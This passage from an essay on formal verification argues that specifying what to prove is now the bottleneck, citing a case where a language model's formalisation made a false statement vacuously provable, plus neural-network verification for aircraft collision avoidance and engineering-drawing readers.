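The wariness is reasonable, because some properties are much harder to define than others. "Does not crash" is easy to agree on and requires no knowledge of what the library is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of its purpose, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To exclude them, someone has to write the rules down, and a language model can get them subtly wrong. *The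 proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. This supports Levenchuk's advice to learn the disciplines that change slowly, since systems engineers have always had the job of stating what a system must do, for whom and in what surroundings.

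Much less has changed for the trained component itself. Engineers can prove that a network meets a requirement when they can state the requirement exactly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did so for small networks in an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where distances and speeds are numbers and a rule about them can be written in one line. But nobody has an exact definition of a pump symbol on a faint scan. The new proofs could guarantee that the software around the three drawing-reading networks never crashes on a malformed file. That would be useful, since most of the code in such a system is ordinary code, but the system would still be right on only 86 percent of the drawings.
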